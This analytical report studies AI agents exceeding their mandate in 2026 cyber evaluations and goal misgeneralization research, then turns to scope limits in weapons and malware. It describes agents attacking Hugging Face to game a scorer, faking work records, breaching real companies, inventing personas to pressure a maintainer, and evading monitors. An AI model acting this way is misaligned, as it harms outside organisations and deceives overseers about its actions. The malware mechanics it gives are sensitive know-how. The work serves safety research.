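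*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) uses about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged to reconstruct what happened. The investigation was done for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. About 1,200 agents had found a way to leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages. Around 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from controlling a small part of one server to having administrator-level access in under 13 hours.

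Many of the agents had been stuck on tasks that were probably impossible. The 898 tasks include 198 (22 per cent) that no model has ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Within hours, agents worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything, but they expected the automatic scorer to check the record of their work and reject flags obtained the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never set up a check of the agents' work records, so the agents could have passed with the flags they already had.

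OpenAI instead says the agents' motive was to find solutions to steal. The investigators' explanation fits the evidence better, because many of the agents were already confident their task had no solution. Both explanations describe specification gaming, since the agents pursued a passing score while OpenAI wanted to know whether they could exploit the weakness.

In their written reasoning, the agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but they joined because it would help the others on the board. Of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly took part. At least one refused, and a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* shows that it judged the attack malicious.

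It is less clear whether the agents had also learned a wrong goal. OpenAI found that training had rewarded some of the habits behind the attack. One agent had earned a reward by copying a hidden answer, and another by taking control of its machine when its tools could not do the job. Such probing became more common as training went on. This was still specification gaming, because the rewards were mistaken, whereas goal misgeneralization can occur even when every reward is correct.

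The agents' cooperation is a better candidate for goal misgeneralization. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes they extended this habit to unauthorised channels. Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to gather information for the others, which would be odd if each agent were pursuing only its own passing score. But the agents that others recruited for these experiments often had little budget left or expected to fail anyway, so they were giving up less than it seems. Wijk and colleagues did not examine the training and could not run the main model, so their investigation cannot confirm OpenAI's explanation.

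OpenAI also missed several chances to prevent the attack. Its agents began leaving each other notes on a message board in May, and one of its teams noticed the board that month. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the board, but they decided it did not have to stop. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken control of the package store. Staff took the store offline, repaired it and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, one day before agents reached the internet again. OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the Hugging Face attack only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion. People who blame institutions for overreach can cite all of this, although nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target.

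The agents also tampered with the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found false records of agents' actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The false records they noticed were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer, not people. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts. Even slight tampering could seriously hamper an investigation of a military agent.

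### Three organisations that Claude breached

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own tests for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. The prompt told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment.

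All three incidents therefore began with a misconfigured test, but the models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to have the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It recognised each time that the system was real, but this never made it stop.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, and then broke further into that company. Early in the run, it had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, but it then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the year on the systems was 2026. An unreleased research model broke into one company's application but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

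Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning the fit between what a model pursues and what people want from it. This is convincing for the research model and mostly convincing for Mythos 5, since both acted on a false belief that Anthropic had given them. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7. Anthropic says the model continued because it assumed the real company was part of the exercise, but reports this reasoning in only two of the four runs. In the other two, the agent may have prioritized finding the flag, which would be specification gaming. The prompt made that easier by setting no limits on where to look. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, but six runs are too few to rule out that a model had learned a wrong goal.

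The earliest of these incidents was in April, and Anthropic identified them on 24 July. The two organisations it had reached had not noticed anything.

### The UK institute's tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, had its own incident between 25 and 28 July. It had given agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters to see what the models could do under the conditions a human attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs, in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face attack, took the other two.

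In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the volunteer who reviewed changes, and when someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The volunteer rejected the code. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it. A general security monitor flagged the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, and staff stopped the runs within about an hour.

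These agents had a clearer mandate than Anthropic's agents did. According to OpenAI's account, the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were out of scope. AISI intended everything outside the simulated networks to be off limits, but the prompt did not explain what the agents could and could not do on the internet.

Misconfiguration explains some of the behaviour, because in a number of runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules. In other runs, the agent had the instructions it needed and went out of bounds anyway. Specification gaming is the simplest explanation for those runs, because the agent was trying to get the flag by any route. But an agent that had learned in training to complete tasks regardless of harm to outsiders would have done the same things, and the published evidence cannot distinguish the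 two explanations. AISI is also unsure when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

### Why the rates differ so much

AISI later ran a test in which the outsiders were simulated too. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports the results AISI published in September. A supply-chain attack reaches its victim through software the victim relies on. A pre-release version of Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, completed such an attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2 per cent of runs without being asked. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent. OpenAI's cyber filters were again switched off. No real connection had been left open by mistake, so that kind of misconfiguration cannot explain the attacks. The rates alone do not show whether the agents were gaming the task or had learned the wrong goal.

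By contrast, Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI as reporting that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI's safety documentation also describes Astra as better at staying within its authorised scope.

Both sets of results could be accurate. AISI's figures count completed attacks, so a model that often tried and failed would get a low score. Astra is much better at cyber tasks than Sol, so its higher rate may partly reflect skill. But Astra's perfect score on OpenAI's test did not predict its behavior on AISI's.

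| Test | Runs or agents | Share that went outside the task |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's review, Claude models | 141,006 | 0.004% (6 runs) |
| ExploitGym, several OpenAI models | Tens of thousands | At most 3.5% (about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face) |
| AISI in July, GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 3% (1 run) |
| AISI in July, Mythos 5 | 43 | 21% (9 runs) |
| AISI simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol | Not given | 6.3% |
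| AISI simulation, GPT-6 Astra | Not given | 29.2% |
| OpenAI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol | Not given | 48% |
| OpenAI's test, GPT-6 Astra | Not given | 0% |

The ExploitGym percentage is based on an assumed total of at least 20,000 agents. It counts only the attack on Hugging Face, so it leaves out agents that used the message board but did not join the attack. The nine Mythos 5 runs were not fully independent, because some agents reused accounts and instructions that earlier agents had left on the internet.

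There is no single rate at which agents overreach. Anthropic does not say how many of its 141,006 runs took place in the misconfigured environments, so its rate may be very low mostly because few agents had the chance to overreach. The rate was above 90 per cent among agents already on OpenAI's message board. An agent seems far more likely to leave its mandate when its task looks impossible, a way out is available and other agents are already using it.

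### What carries over to a military mission

None of the 2026 cases was a state operation against an enemy, and such an operation would lack several of their causes. A military agent would normally be told that its targets were real, so it would not make the mistake that Anthropic's prompt encouraged. Its operators could specify which systems were off limits and approve the important steps, as the people behind GTG-1002 did. The US Army says its agents have not strayed, which is consistent with the laboratories' results because a person remains in the loop for all of those agents' work.

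Ordinary safeguards might also help a great deal. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI repeated the test with the standing instructions and surrounding software that its commercial products use, and found that the agents' tendency to compromise outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold. If 3.5 per cent of 20,000 agents, or 700, would otherwise have joined the attack, a hundredfold reduction would leave seven. Seven agents could still do damage, and OpenAI calls some of these experiments preliminary, but the result suggests that rates measured without these safeguards are a poor guide to how agents would behave in a carefully run system.

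A military could not keep every safeguard, though. The filters that OpenAI and AISI switched off are meant to block cyberattacks, which an agent on an offensive mission has to carry out. The military could still keep the instructions about scope and have a second model review risky actions. It would need to test that combination itself, because the result would be a different system from a commercial product that refuses to attack anyone.

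An intelligence service could also give an agent an impossible task much like the ones in ExploitGym. It might order the agent to fetch a document from a foreign ministry's network without knowing that the ministry had moved the document to a computer with no outside connection. The agent might then try to get in through a supplier in a neutral country or an official's family. If training had taught it to look for another way in whenever the permitted one failed, it could do the same on the mission, even though the mission wouldn't be scored.

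The evidence supports one important claim made by the pessimists, that capable agents sometimes exceed their mandate unprovoked by an enemy, and even when they recognise that they are doing so. It does not show that they would do so often under good supervision. The laboratories' mistakes also support the view that institutions create the conditions for overreach, but they do not explain why one model stopped when it encountered a real company and another carried on.

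Controlled trials could settle much of this. Researchers could give the same model an offensive mission on a simulated network and change one condition at a time, such as whether a permitted route exists, whether the mandate names the outside systems, or whether a second model reviews risky actions. They should count failed attempts as well as completed attacks. If the agent still exceeded its mandate when it knew that doing so would forfeit the score, that would suggest a learned tendency.

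Investigators would need the training records to find out where such a tendency came from. METR wants outside experts to be able to analyse training data and run the models involved, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. For state operations, the decisive evidence would be an agent's written orders and a complete log of what it did, including on missions where nothing went wrong.

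## Does an adaptive enemy hide a wrongly learned goal?

The agents that strayed from their tasks in 2026 did so in tests, where nobody was trying to make them fail. In a war, an enemy would study a state's agents and weapons, provoke them and feed them false information. If a system had learned the wrong goal, this pressure might expose the fault. It might also hide it, because operators could blame the enemy for the system's odd behavior and never suspect its goal.

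Pessimists expect an adaptive enemy to hide a wrongly learned goal, while people who trust command and testing can answer that nothing exposes such a fault faster than an opponent. The pessimists are right only if tests missed the fault beforehand and operators misread it once it appears.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration of goal misgeneralization comes from a video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned a reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had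 learned to go right, which in training had earned the same reward as going to the coin.

The reward was correct throughout, so rewriting it would not have helped. More varied training made the agent pursue the coin far more reliably, even when the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels.

A simple count of successes could have missed the fault, because an agent can often run into the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent, trained in the same way, that got the coin in 59 per cent of levels, a score that could be mistaken for mediocre coin collecting. A program that only moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.5 per cent.

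In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent used keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. Keys were scarce in training, so it made sense to collect every one. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agent collected all of them before it opened the remaining chests. An espionage agent trained on networks where passwords were scarce might likewise keep stealing passwords long after it had enough to reach the file its operators wanted.

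Shah and colleagues' *Goal Misgeneralization* includes two cases that are closer to war. In one, an agent collected apples while monsters chased it, and could pick up shields for protection. It trained in 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters, removing the threat it had almost always faced in training, but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. A network defender trained only under attack might similarly keep tightening its defences after a ceasefire.

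In the other case, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to follow an expert partner. The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that always took a wrong order. The agent kept following it and losing points, even though it could observe its score. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did little harm. An enemy who could impersonate a trusted drone would therefore gain more from an agent that follows capably than from one that no longer works.

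### Evidence from language-model agents

Most of these experiments used small game-playing programs. Shah and colleagues also tested Gopher, a large language model, by showing it ten worked sums that each had two unknown values. When they asked it to work out 6 + 2, it output "What's 6?" before giving the answer. The examples fitted both "ask for whatever is missing" and "always ask something first".

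Clear cases of a wrongly learned goal in current agents are still scarce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the moved coin as its example. The best candidate among the 2026 incidents is the case of the OpenAI agents that carried a habit of cooperation into unauthorised channels, but it remains unconfirmed. Researchers have therefore begun to build models that fail in a known way.

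In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) taught a small language model to respond to multiple-choice questions as either of two characters. "Alice" answered correctly when a question was labelled A and refused when it was labelled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to A questions only. Accuracy on those rose from 40 to 63 per cent, while accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40 per cent to zero. The model still had the knowledge to answer the B questions, but it refused them because the training had selected Alice.

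If the labels had been "exercise" and "real operation", a developer who saw only the exercises would have seen steady improvement. The researchers say their construction may not closely resemble natural failures. The construction proves that good results in training can occur alongside complete failure elsewhere, but it doesn't show how often this happens without deliberate design.

An agent can also start with the right goal and lose it during a task. *Technical Report* (2025) found that every language-model agent it tested drifted from its goal to some extent under adversarial pressure, and drifted more after working longer on an intermediate goal. Newer models have improved. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that most leading models resisted this kind of pressure in a simulated stock-trading task. But when given the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often drifted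 the same way.

Unlike goal misgeneralization, goal drift can occur even when the training was sound, but an operator would find it hard to tell the two apart. An enemy who could insert text into the records that agents pass to each other might cause drift deliberately.

### Why random tests miss a rare trigger

Suppose a wrongly learned goal affects a system's behaviour in only one situation in 100,000, and testers try 10,000 situations at random. The chance that they never find the fault is 0.99999^10,000, or about 90 per cent. They would need about 300,000 tests to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

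The system then enters service and takes part in 10,000 engagements. If situations still arise by chance, the expected number of failures is 0.1, so the system will probably finish the war without one. If an enemy knows the trigger and can force it in 1 per cent of engagements, a thousand times as often as it would arise by chance, the expected number of failures for the same system is 100.

Ordinary training can overlook a rare fault for the same reason. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves this for an agent whose score runs from 0 to 1. Let α be the share of training situations in which pursuing the wrong goal lowers the score. Always pursuing the wrong goal then lowers the agent's average score by at most α. Training rarely finds the best possible agent and stops within a small distance, ε, of the best score.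 If α is no larger than ε, training can settle on an agent with the wrong goal. For example, if α is one in 100,000 and ε is one in 1,000, the wrong goal uses up at most a hundredth of the shortfall that training tolerates.

The theorem shows that this can occur, but it need not, because a training method may happen to favour the right goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about training that fits two different goals equally well.

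Extra tests help only if they resemble the war. Barzdukas and colleagues point to extensive evidence that leading models can distinguish artificial tests from real use. If a fault appears only when the model detects a real operation, running more exercises that it can detect as artificial will not reveal the fault.

The calculation also assumes that the enemy finds the trigger. An enemy trying situations at random would need 100,000 attempts on average and would do no better than the testers. The pessimists therefore need evidence that a deliberate search is much faster.

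### How attackers beat superhuman Go programs

Some of the best evidence comes from the board game Go, which the leading programs play far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The attacker won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, using less than 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. It played Go so badly that it lost to amateurs, but it beat KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones, then capturing the ring because KataGo did not detect the threat.

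Wang and colleagues had found an easier trick first. They trained an attacker that fooled KataGo into ending the game too early when KataGo played without looking ahead. After they blocked that trick with a fixed rule, they trained a new attacker, which learned the ring attack instead.

The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see inside it. An enemy might get similar access by capturing a drone, or by buying the commercial model behind a state's agent. Such access may not always be necessary, because the ring attack also worked against other Go programs, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

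KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attack to the program's training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others by training new attackers against them (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024).

| Defence | What the new attackers achieved |
|---|---|
| Training on positions from the ring attack | One won 91% of games with a different trick. Another won 56% with a new kind of ring, even when KataGo searched very deeply |
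| Nine rounds of alternately training attacker and defender | One won 81% of games, but only 4% when the defender searched eight times as much. Another won 42% against a very deep search |
| A different type of neural network | One won 78% of games with a ring attack |

The defences made attacks harder, and Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any single known attack took few resources. But none of the defences held against an attacker that could adapt. The newest KataGo network the researchers attacked dates from May 2024, so later ones may be better protected.

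An enemy can also limit what a system can do. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studies game-playing agents, mostly in small versions of poker, whose opponent can remove some of their moves. Removing well-chosen moves did 2.2 times as much harm as removing moves at random in a game with 50 possible states, and 4.8 times as much in a related game with 5,531. The agents did not recover with further training. If the pattern extends beyond small games, an enemy who cuts the right communication link could do far more damage than the random breakdowns that testers usually simulate.

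These attacks exploited weaknesses in ability. KataGo was still playing to win when it misjudged the ring. The Go results are therefore strong evidence that a deliberate search can find weaknesses that enormous amounts of practice missed, but they do not show that it can find a wrongly learned goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues provide some evidence on whether it can, from experiments where the search was meant to help the agent.

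### Why operators may misread the failure

Failures in war are often less obvious than KataGo's lost games. Suppose the defence ministry's network defender has learned to keep its count of intrusions low, and an enemy starts logging in with administrators' stolen passwords. The agent locks out the administrators. An agent with the right goal might do the same for a few hours, because it could not tell them from the intruders. The officer on duty would therefore have good reason to blame the stolen passwords rather than the agent's goal.

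Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 such agents (5 per cent) have learned a wrong goal. In peacetime, each of these has a 50 per cent chance of doing something anomalous over a given period, and each sound agent has a 1 per cent chance. Operators would then expect to see anomalies in 25 of the faulty agents and in nine or ten of the 950 sound ones. An agent that shows an anomaly therefore has a 72 per cent chance of having a wrong goal, up from 5 per cent.

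In wartime, jamming, damage and deception make all the agents behave more strangely. If the probability of an anomaly rises to 0.65 for the faulty agents and 0.3 for the sound ones, about 33 faulty agents and 285 sound ones produce anomalies. A single anomaly then raises the chance that an agent has a wrong goal to only 10 per cent. Operators see anomalies from more of the faulty agents, but each anomaly is much weaker evidence of a fault.

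These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a fielded system. The result depends mostly on how often sound agents misbehave under attack. If the enemy could cause anomalies in only 5 per cent of sound agents instead of 30, one anomaly would raise the chance that an agent is faulty to about 41 per cent. Making agents harder to jam and deceive would therefore also make faulty ones easier to recognise.

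Several anomalies in the same agent would also help reveal a wrongly learned goal. With the wartime numbers, five independent anomalies would make such a goal about as likely as a single anomaly does in peacetime. But the anomalies would seldom be independent, because a jammer that confuses a sound agent once will probably confuse it again.

Investigators who find evidence of an enemy attack can also stop looking too soon. In Sahoo's hypothetical drone mission, the commander traces the drones' false belief about a target to one corrupted source and flags that source for the whole formation. The review after the mission identifies the source as the root cause, but it also notes separately that one drone largely ignored its correction and needs stricter checks. An investigator who stopped at the enemy's false data would have returned that drone to service unchanged.

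Checking each step of an agent's work may not solve the problem either. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the evidence for models that grade an agent's reasoning step by step comes mainly from mathematics, where each step can be checked on its own. That evidence does not show that these models can detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task. For example, each time an agent blocks a suspicious account, the step can look reasonable, even if the agent eventually leaves nobody with access.

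Looking inside the agent can also mislead an investigator. Langosco and colleagues found that two parts of their CoinRun agent had learned different substitutes for the coin. The part that chose its moves had learned to go right, while the part that estimated its future reward gave higher estimates for a particular place. An investigator who examined only the estimates would have misjudged what the agent would do.

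### Systems that keep learning from the battlefield

Most AI systems stop learning before they enter service, but Areej, in Homeland Security Newswire, worries about weapons that would keep learning in service. An enemy could create some of the data those weapons learned from. For example, an intruder might send harmless traffic in an unusual pattern for weeks, until an AI defending the network had learned to ignore it, then use the same pattern for an attack.

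An agent that learns on the job can also do damage before experience corrects it. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned rewards by cutting down trees, which grew back more slowly as fewer remained. While the agent was clumsy, learning to cut faster always helped. Once it became skilful, it usually felled every tree and then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In versions where the trees could not grow back once all were gone, it could not recover.

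Retraining after a failure may not remove the original goal. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to seek an object of one shape and colour in a maze, then trained many of them to seek a different object. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second object did not have. These agents were simple, so the result may not carry over to large language models.

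Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately built a language model that resisted retraining more thoroughly. Its questions were labelled with years from 2024 to 2027. Training on the 2025 questions improved its answers for that year, but it still failed on 2026 and 2027. After further training on 2026, it still failed on 2027. A force that updated an agent like this after every campaign would always be correcting the previous year's behaviour.

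Continued learning also has advantages. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a Go program might resist attacks better if it could update itself while an attacker was still looking for a weakness. *CoinRun* describes an agent that kept learning in the changed levels, without reward information, and went back for the coin in a situation where the ordinary agent got stuck.

However, a system that keeps changing is harder for investigators to diagnose, because the version that caused a failure may no longer exist by the time they examine the failure. A force could avoid this by saving a copy of the system before each update, along with the data used for that update. Brown and Young could predict much of an agent's behaviour in new mazes from its training history, which suggests that such records would be useful.

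### The enemy as a tester

An enemy who forces a rare failure 100 times in 10,000 engagements creates confusion, but also shows the operators a failure that their own tests would probably never have found. This could be valuable. In Tseng and colleagues' nine-round defence, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the program to resist them, and in a war the enemy would be finding the attacks.

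Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a related idea as a training method. A simulated mouse searched mazes for cheese, which was usually in the top left corner. With ordinary random training, the mouse learned to go to the corner rather than to the cheese, unless about 10 per cent of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. The researchers then added an adversary that selected mazes with the most *regret*, the gap between the mouse's score and the best possible score. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret when the cheese is not in the corner, so the adversary kept selecting such mazes until the mouse learned to look for the cheese.

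With this help, training succeeded even when only 1 per cent of the original mazes had the cheese elsewhere. The study's most capable adversary, which could alter mazes and knew the best possible score for each, worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 could reveal the wrong goal, the same rarity as in the testing calculation above. Adversaries that had to estimate the best score did worse, and in one game the more flexible of them did worse than random training. The researchers also prove that an ideal version of the method would entirely prevent goal misgeneralization in the situations the adversary can create.

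This is good evidence that an opponent can find a wrongly learned goal as well as a weakness in ability. But the experiment gave the agent a reliable signal of the true goal in every maze. The mouse's reward immediately showed that it had failed when it ran to the empty corner. War does not provide such a signal. If a drone strikes a truck under jamming, it may be days before anyone knows whether the truck was a lawful target, and the enemy may lie about it.

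A real enemy also has different aims from a training adversary. The adversary in the experiment revealed every weakness it found by exploiting it immediately. An enemy who finds a radio signal that makes drones abandon their patrol might save it for a major attack. The enemy may also have no interest in provoking some kinds of overreach. If a drone with a wrong goal harms civilians in a neutral country without weakening its own side, the enemy gains little militarily from causing this again, although a propagandist might still want to.

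If the enemy saves a discovery for later, somebody might fix the fault in the meantime. But using it often risks revealing the fault, since 100 failures with the same trigger form a pattern that jamming alone is unlikely to explain. Operators are therefore most likely to diagnose the fault when the enemy repeats a trick and they have kept enough records to compare the cases. Copies of a system make the comparison easier. If ten drones received the same false message and only one ignored the order to disregard it, that drone needs a closer look.

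Sahoo suggests that operators could get information without waiting for the enemy by occasionally sending the agent a small, harmless correction that it could not distinguish from an ordinary order. If the agent resisted, operators would learn of a problem before anything important depended on its obedience. The test would miss some faults, because an agent could obey every small correction and still have learned to protect its record.

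Investigators can also rerun a failure on a copy of the system. It would be better to keep the situation the same and correct the agent's information than to remove everything the enemy did, which may also remove the trigger and make a faulty agent look sound. For the network defender, they would recreate the flood of suspicious logins and tell the agent exactly which ones came from real administrators. A sound agent should let the administrators back in, while an agent protecting its count might keep them out.

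In the invented example, suppose a faulty agent fails this rerun 80 per cent of the time and a sound one 5 per cent of the time. A failed rerun would raise the chance of a wrong goal from 10 per cent to about 65 per cent. The enemy's interference would no longer matter much, provided the force had saved the logs, kept a copy of the agent and assigned someone to run the test. Even at 10 per cent, a commander might want to withdraw the agent if it could do enough harm.

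An adaptive enemy is therefore likely to expose a wrongly learned goal more often than peacetime use would, while making the cause of the resulting failure harder to recognise. The pessimists have good reason for their claims about the limits of testing, but their claim that the failure will go undiagnosed depends much more on how the armed force investigates.

### A trial with planted goals

No published experiment has measured how well people recognise an agent's wrong goal while somebody is attacking the system. Researchers could measure this on a simulated military network by training a set of network-defence agents and giving a few of them a wrong goal, perhaps with a method like that of Barzdukas and colleagues. Experienced operators would supervise all the agents without knowing how many were faulty, or which ones.

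Each group of operators would work through a quiet period and a period under attack. Only some of the attackers would have a copy of the agents to practise on, which would show how much the attackers' success depended on access. Some attackers would use every weakness as soon as they found it, and others could save theirs for a final assault. The researchers would record how many failures occurred before the operators identified a faulty agent, and how many sound agents they wrongly blamed.

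If the operators saw the failures under attack but blamed them on jamming, that would be the first direct evidence for the pessimists' view that operators misread such failures in wartime. If they identified the faulty agents sooner than in the quiet period, the enemy's attacks would have done more to expose the faults than to hide them. The researchers could then repeat the trial with complete logs and time for reruns. If the operators did much better, that would suggest that the armed force's procedures were the main obstacle, as those who blame institutions would expect.

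Planted goals may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, so the trial would need a check against real cases. The most useful cases would be wartime failures that an armed force had already attributed to the enemy. Investigators could rerun a random sample with corrected information and count how many agents still did the wrong thing.

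## Can limits built into a weapon or cyber payload hold?

An armed force can restrict what a system is able to do without being sure what the system has learned. A drone with fuel for 40 minutes cannot fly for an hour, whether or not its goal is the right one. People who trust command and testing rely heavily on such limits, because the limits work even if nobody has diagnosed the fault. Pessimists reply that an enemy, a faulty clock or the system itself can defeat them.

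Scope limiters can restrict what a system recognises as a target, which machine can unlock its payload, where and how long it operates, and how many copies it makes. Remote recall and self-destruction take it out of service.

### Limits on the target

A weapon that recognises its own targets compares its sensor readings with a stored description. Israel's Harpy drone, in service since the 1990s, can find and attack radars whose positions nobody knew at launch, as TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* notes. This limit rules out schools, buses and much else, because they do not transmit like an air-defence radar. But a radar signal identifies a type of equipment, not its owner. In March 2003 an American F-16 fired a radar-seeking missile that hit the radar of an American Patriot battery. An enemy can also set up a cheap transmitter as a decoy.

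A target description is harder to check when software has learned it from examples. In a Swedish test in January 2026, a small drone found several objects on a snowy range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and bombed it. A pilot stood by with a working link, but nobody intervened. One success on a range is little evidence of what else the software might rank as valuable. Stuxnet's makers knew the plant well enough to write the conditions for sabotage by hand, which avoided this problem.

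Gauss, a spying program that Kaspersky discovered in 2012, had a stricter limiter. It carried an encrypted payload but not the key. On each computer, Gauss paired each folder that Windows searches for programs with the name of each folder that held installed software. It added a fixed string to each pair and ran the result through a scrambling function 10,000 times. If the output matched a stored value, Gauss repeated the process on that pair with a different string to produce the key. Only a computer with the right pair of names could unlock the payload.

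The lock works even after other people obtain the program, because analysts cannot work backwards from the stored value to the names. Kaspersky tried millions of combinations and then appealed publicly for help, but nobody seems to have announced a solution. The lock also tends to fail safely, since the payload stays locked if someone at the target renames the folder.

This kind of lock has three weaknesses. The makers must know an exact detail of the target beforehand, and another computer might share it. Outsiders cannot check what the payload would do. The lock also covers only the payload, and the rest of Gauss stole passwords and bank details without a key from at least 2,500 computers, most of them in Lebanon.

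### Limits on place and time

A drone can check its position against a boundary that people have drawn. The Swedish drone used such a map, but people have much more experience with these limits on civilian drones. For years the Chinese manufacturer DJI programmed its drones not to take off near airports, and some owners got around the restriction with modified software. An enemy could instead broadcast false satellite-navigation signals to make a drone outside its area calculate that it is inside.

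Software has no such position, so its makers need a substitute. The criminals behind DarkSide, the ransomware that disrupted an American fuel pipeline in 2021, programmed it to check a computer's language settings and skip Russian-language machines. That check would spare a Russian-language laptop in Boston but not an English-language computer in Moscow. A similar check might have spared the Pennsylvania hospitals that NotPetya hit, but a worm confined to Ukrainian-language machines would have missed many Ukrainian businesses that worked in Russian.

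An expiry date is a simple limit. The program checks the computer's clock and stops once the date has passed. Stuxnet had an expiry date, and Code Red, a worm from July 2001, had a similar limit that let it copy itself only during the first 19 days of a month. Some infected machines with wrong clocks kept spreading Code Red after the cut-off, which helped the outbreak restart on 1 August. The limit also did little to reduce the damage before the cut-off. On 19 July, the worm infected more than 350,000 computers in under 14 hours.

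Even a well-meant worm can do harm before the date when it is set to delete itself. Welchia, released in August 2003, removed another worm, Blaster, and installed Microsoft's patch for the flaw that Blaster exploited. It was due to delete itself at the start of 2004, but long before then its search for new machines had clogged networks, including one shared by the US Navy and Marine Corps. The defence ministry's clean-up tool in the earlier example could fail in the same way.

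### Limits on the number of copies

Robert Morris, who wrote the 1988 worm, wanted it to run only once on each computer. A new copy checked whether another was already running, and if so, one of them was supposed to shut down. Morris feared that administrators would stop the worm by faking a reply, so he made about one copy in seven keep running regardless. The limit worked as he wrote it, but one in seven was far too many because the worm reached the same machines much more often than he expected. The extra copies accumulated until the machines stalled.

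A calculation shows why such numbers are hard to choose. Suppose each copy of a worm may try three new hosts, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.3. Each copy then makes 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 new copies on average, so the original leads to an average of 0.9 copies in the first generation, 0.81 in the second, and so on. The expected total, including the original, is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

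Suppose the testers slightly underestimated the worm, and the true probability is 0.4. Each copy then makes an average of 1.2 new ones, and the twentieth generation has an expected 1.2^20, or about 38, copies. The expected total grows until the worm starts to run out of hosts. If an expiry date stops it after the twentieth generation, the expected total is (1.2^21 − 1)/0.2, or about 225.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | New copies per copy | Expected total without a date | Expected total if it stops after generation 20 |
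|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 10 | About 9 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | Grows until hosts run short | About 225 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | Grows until hosts run short | About 10,000 |

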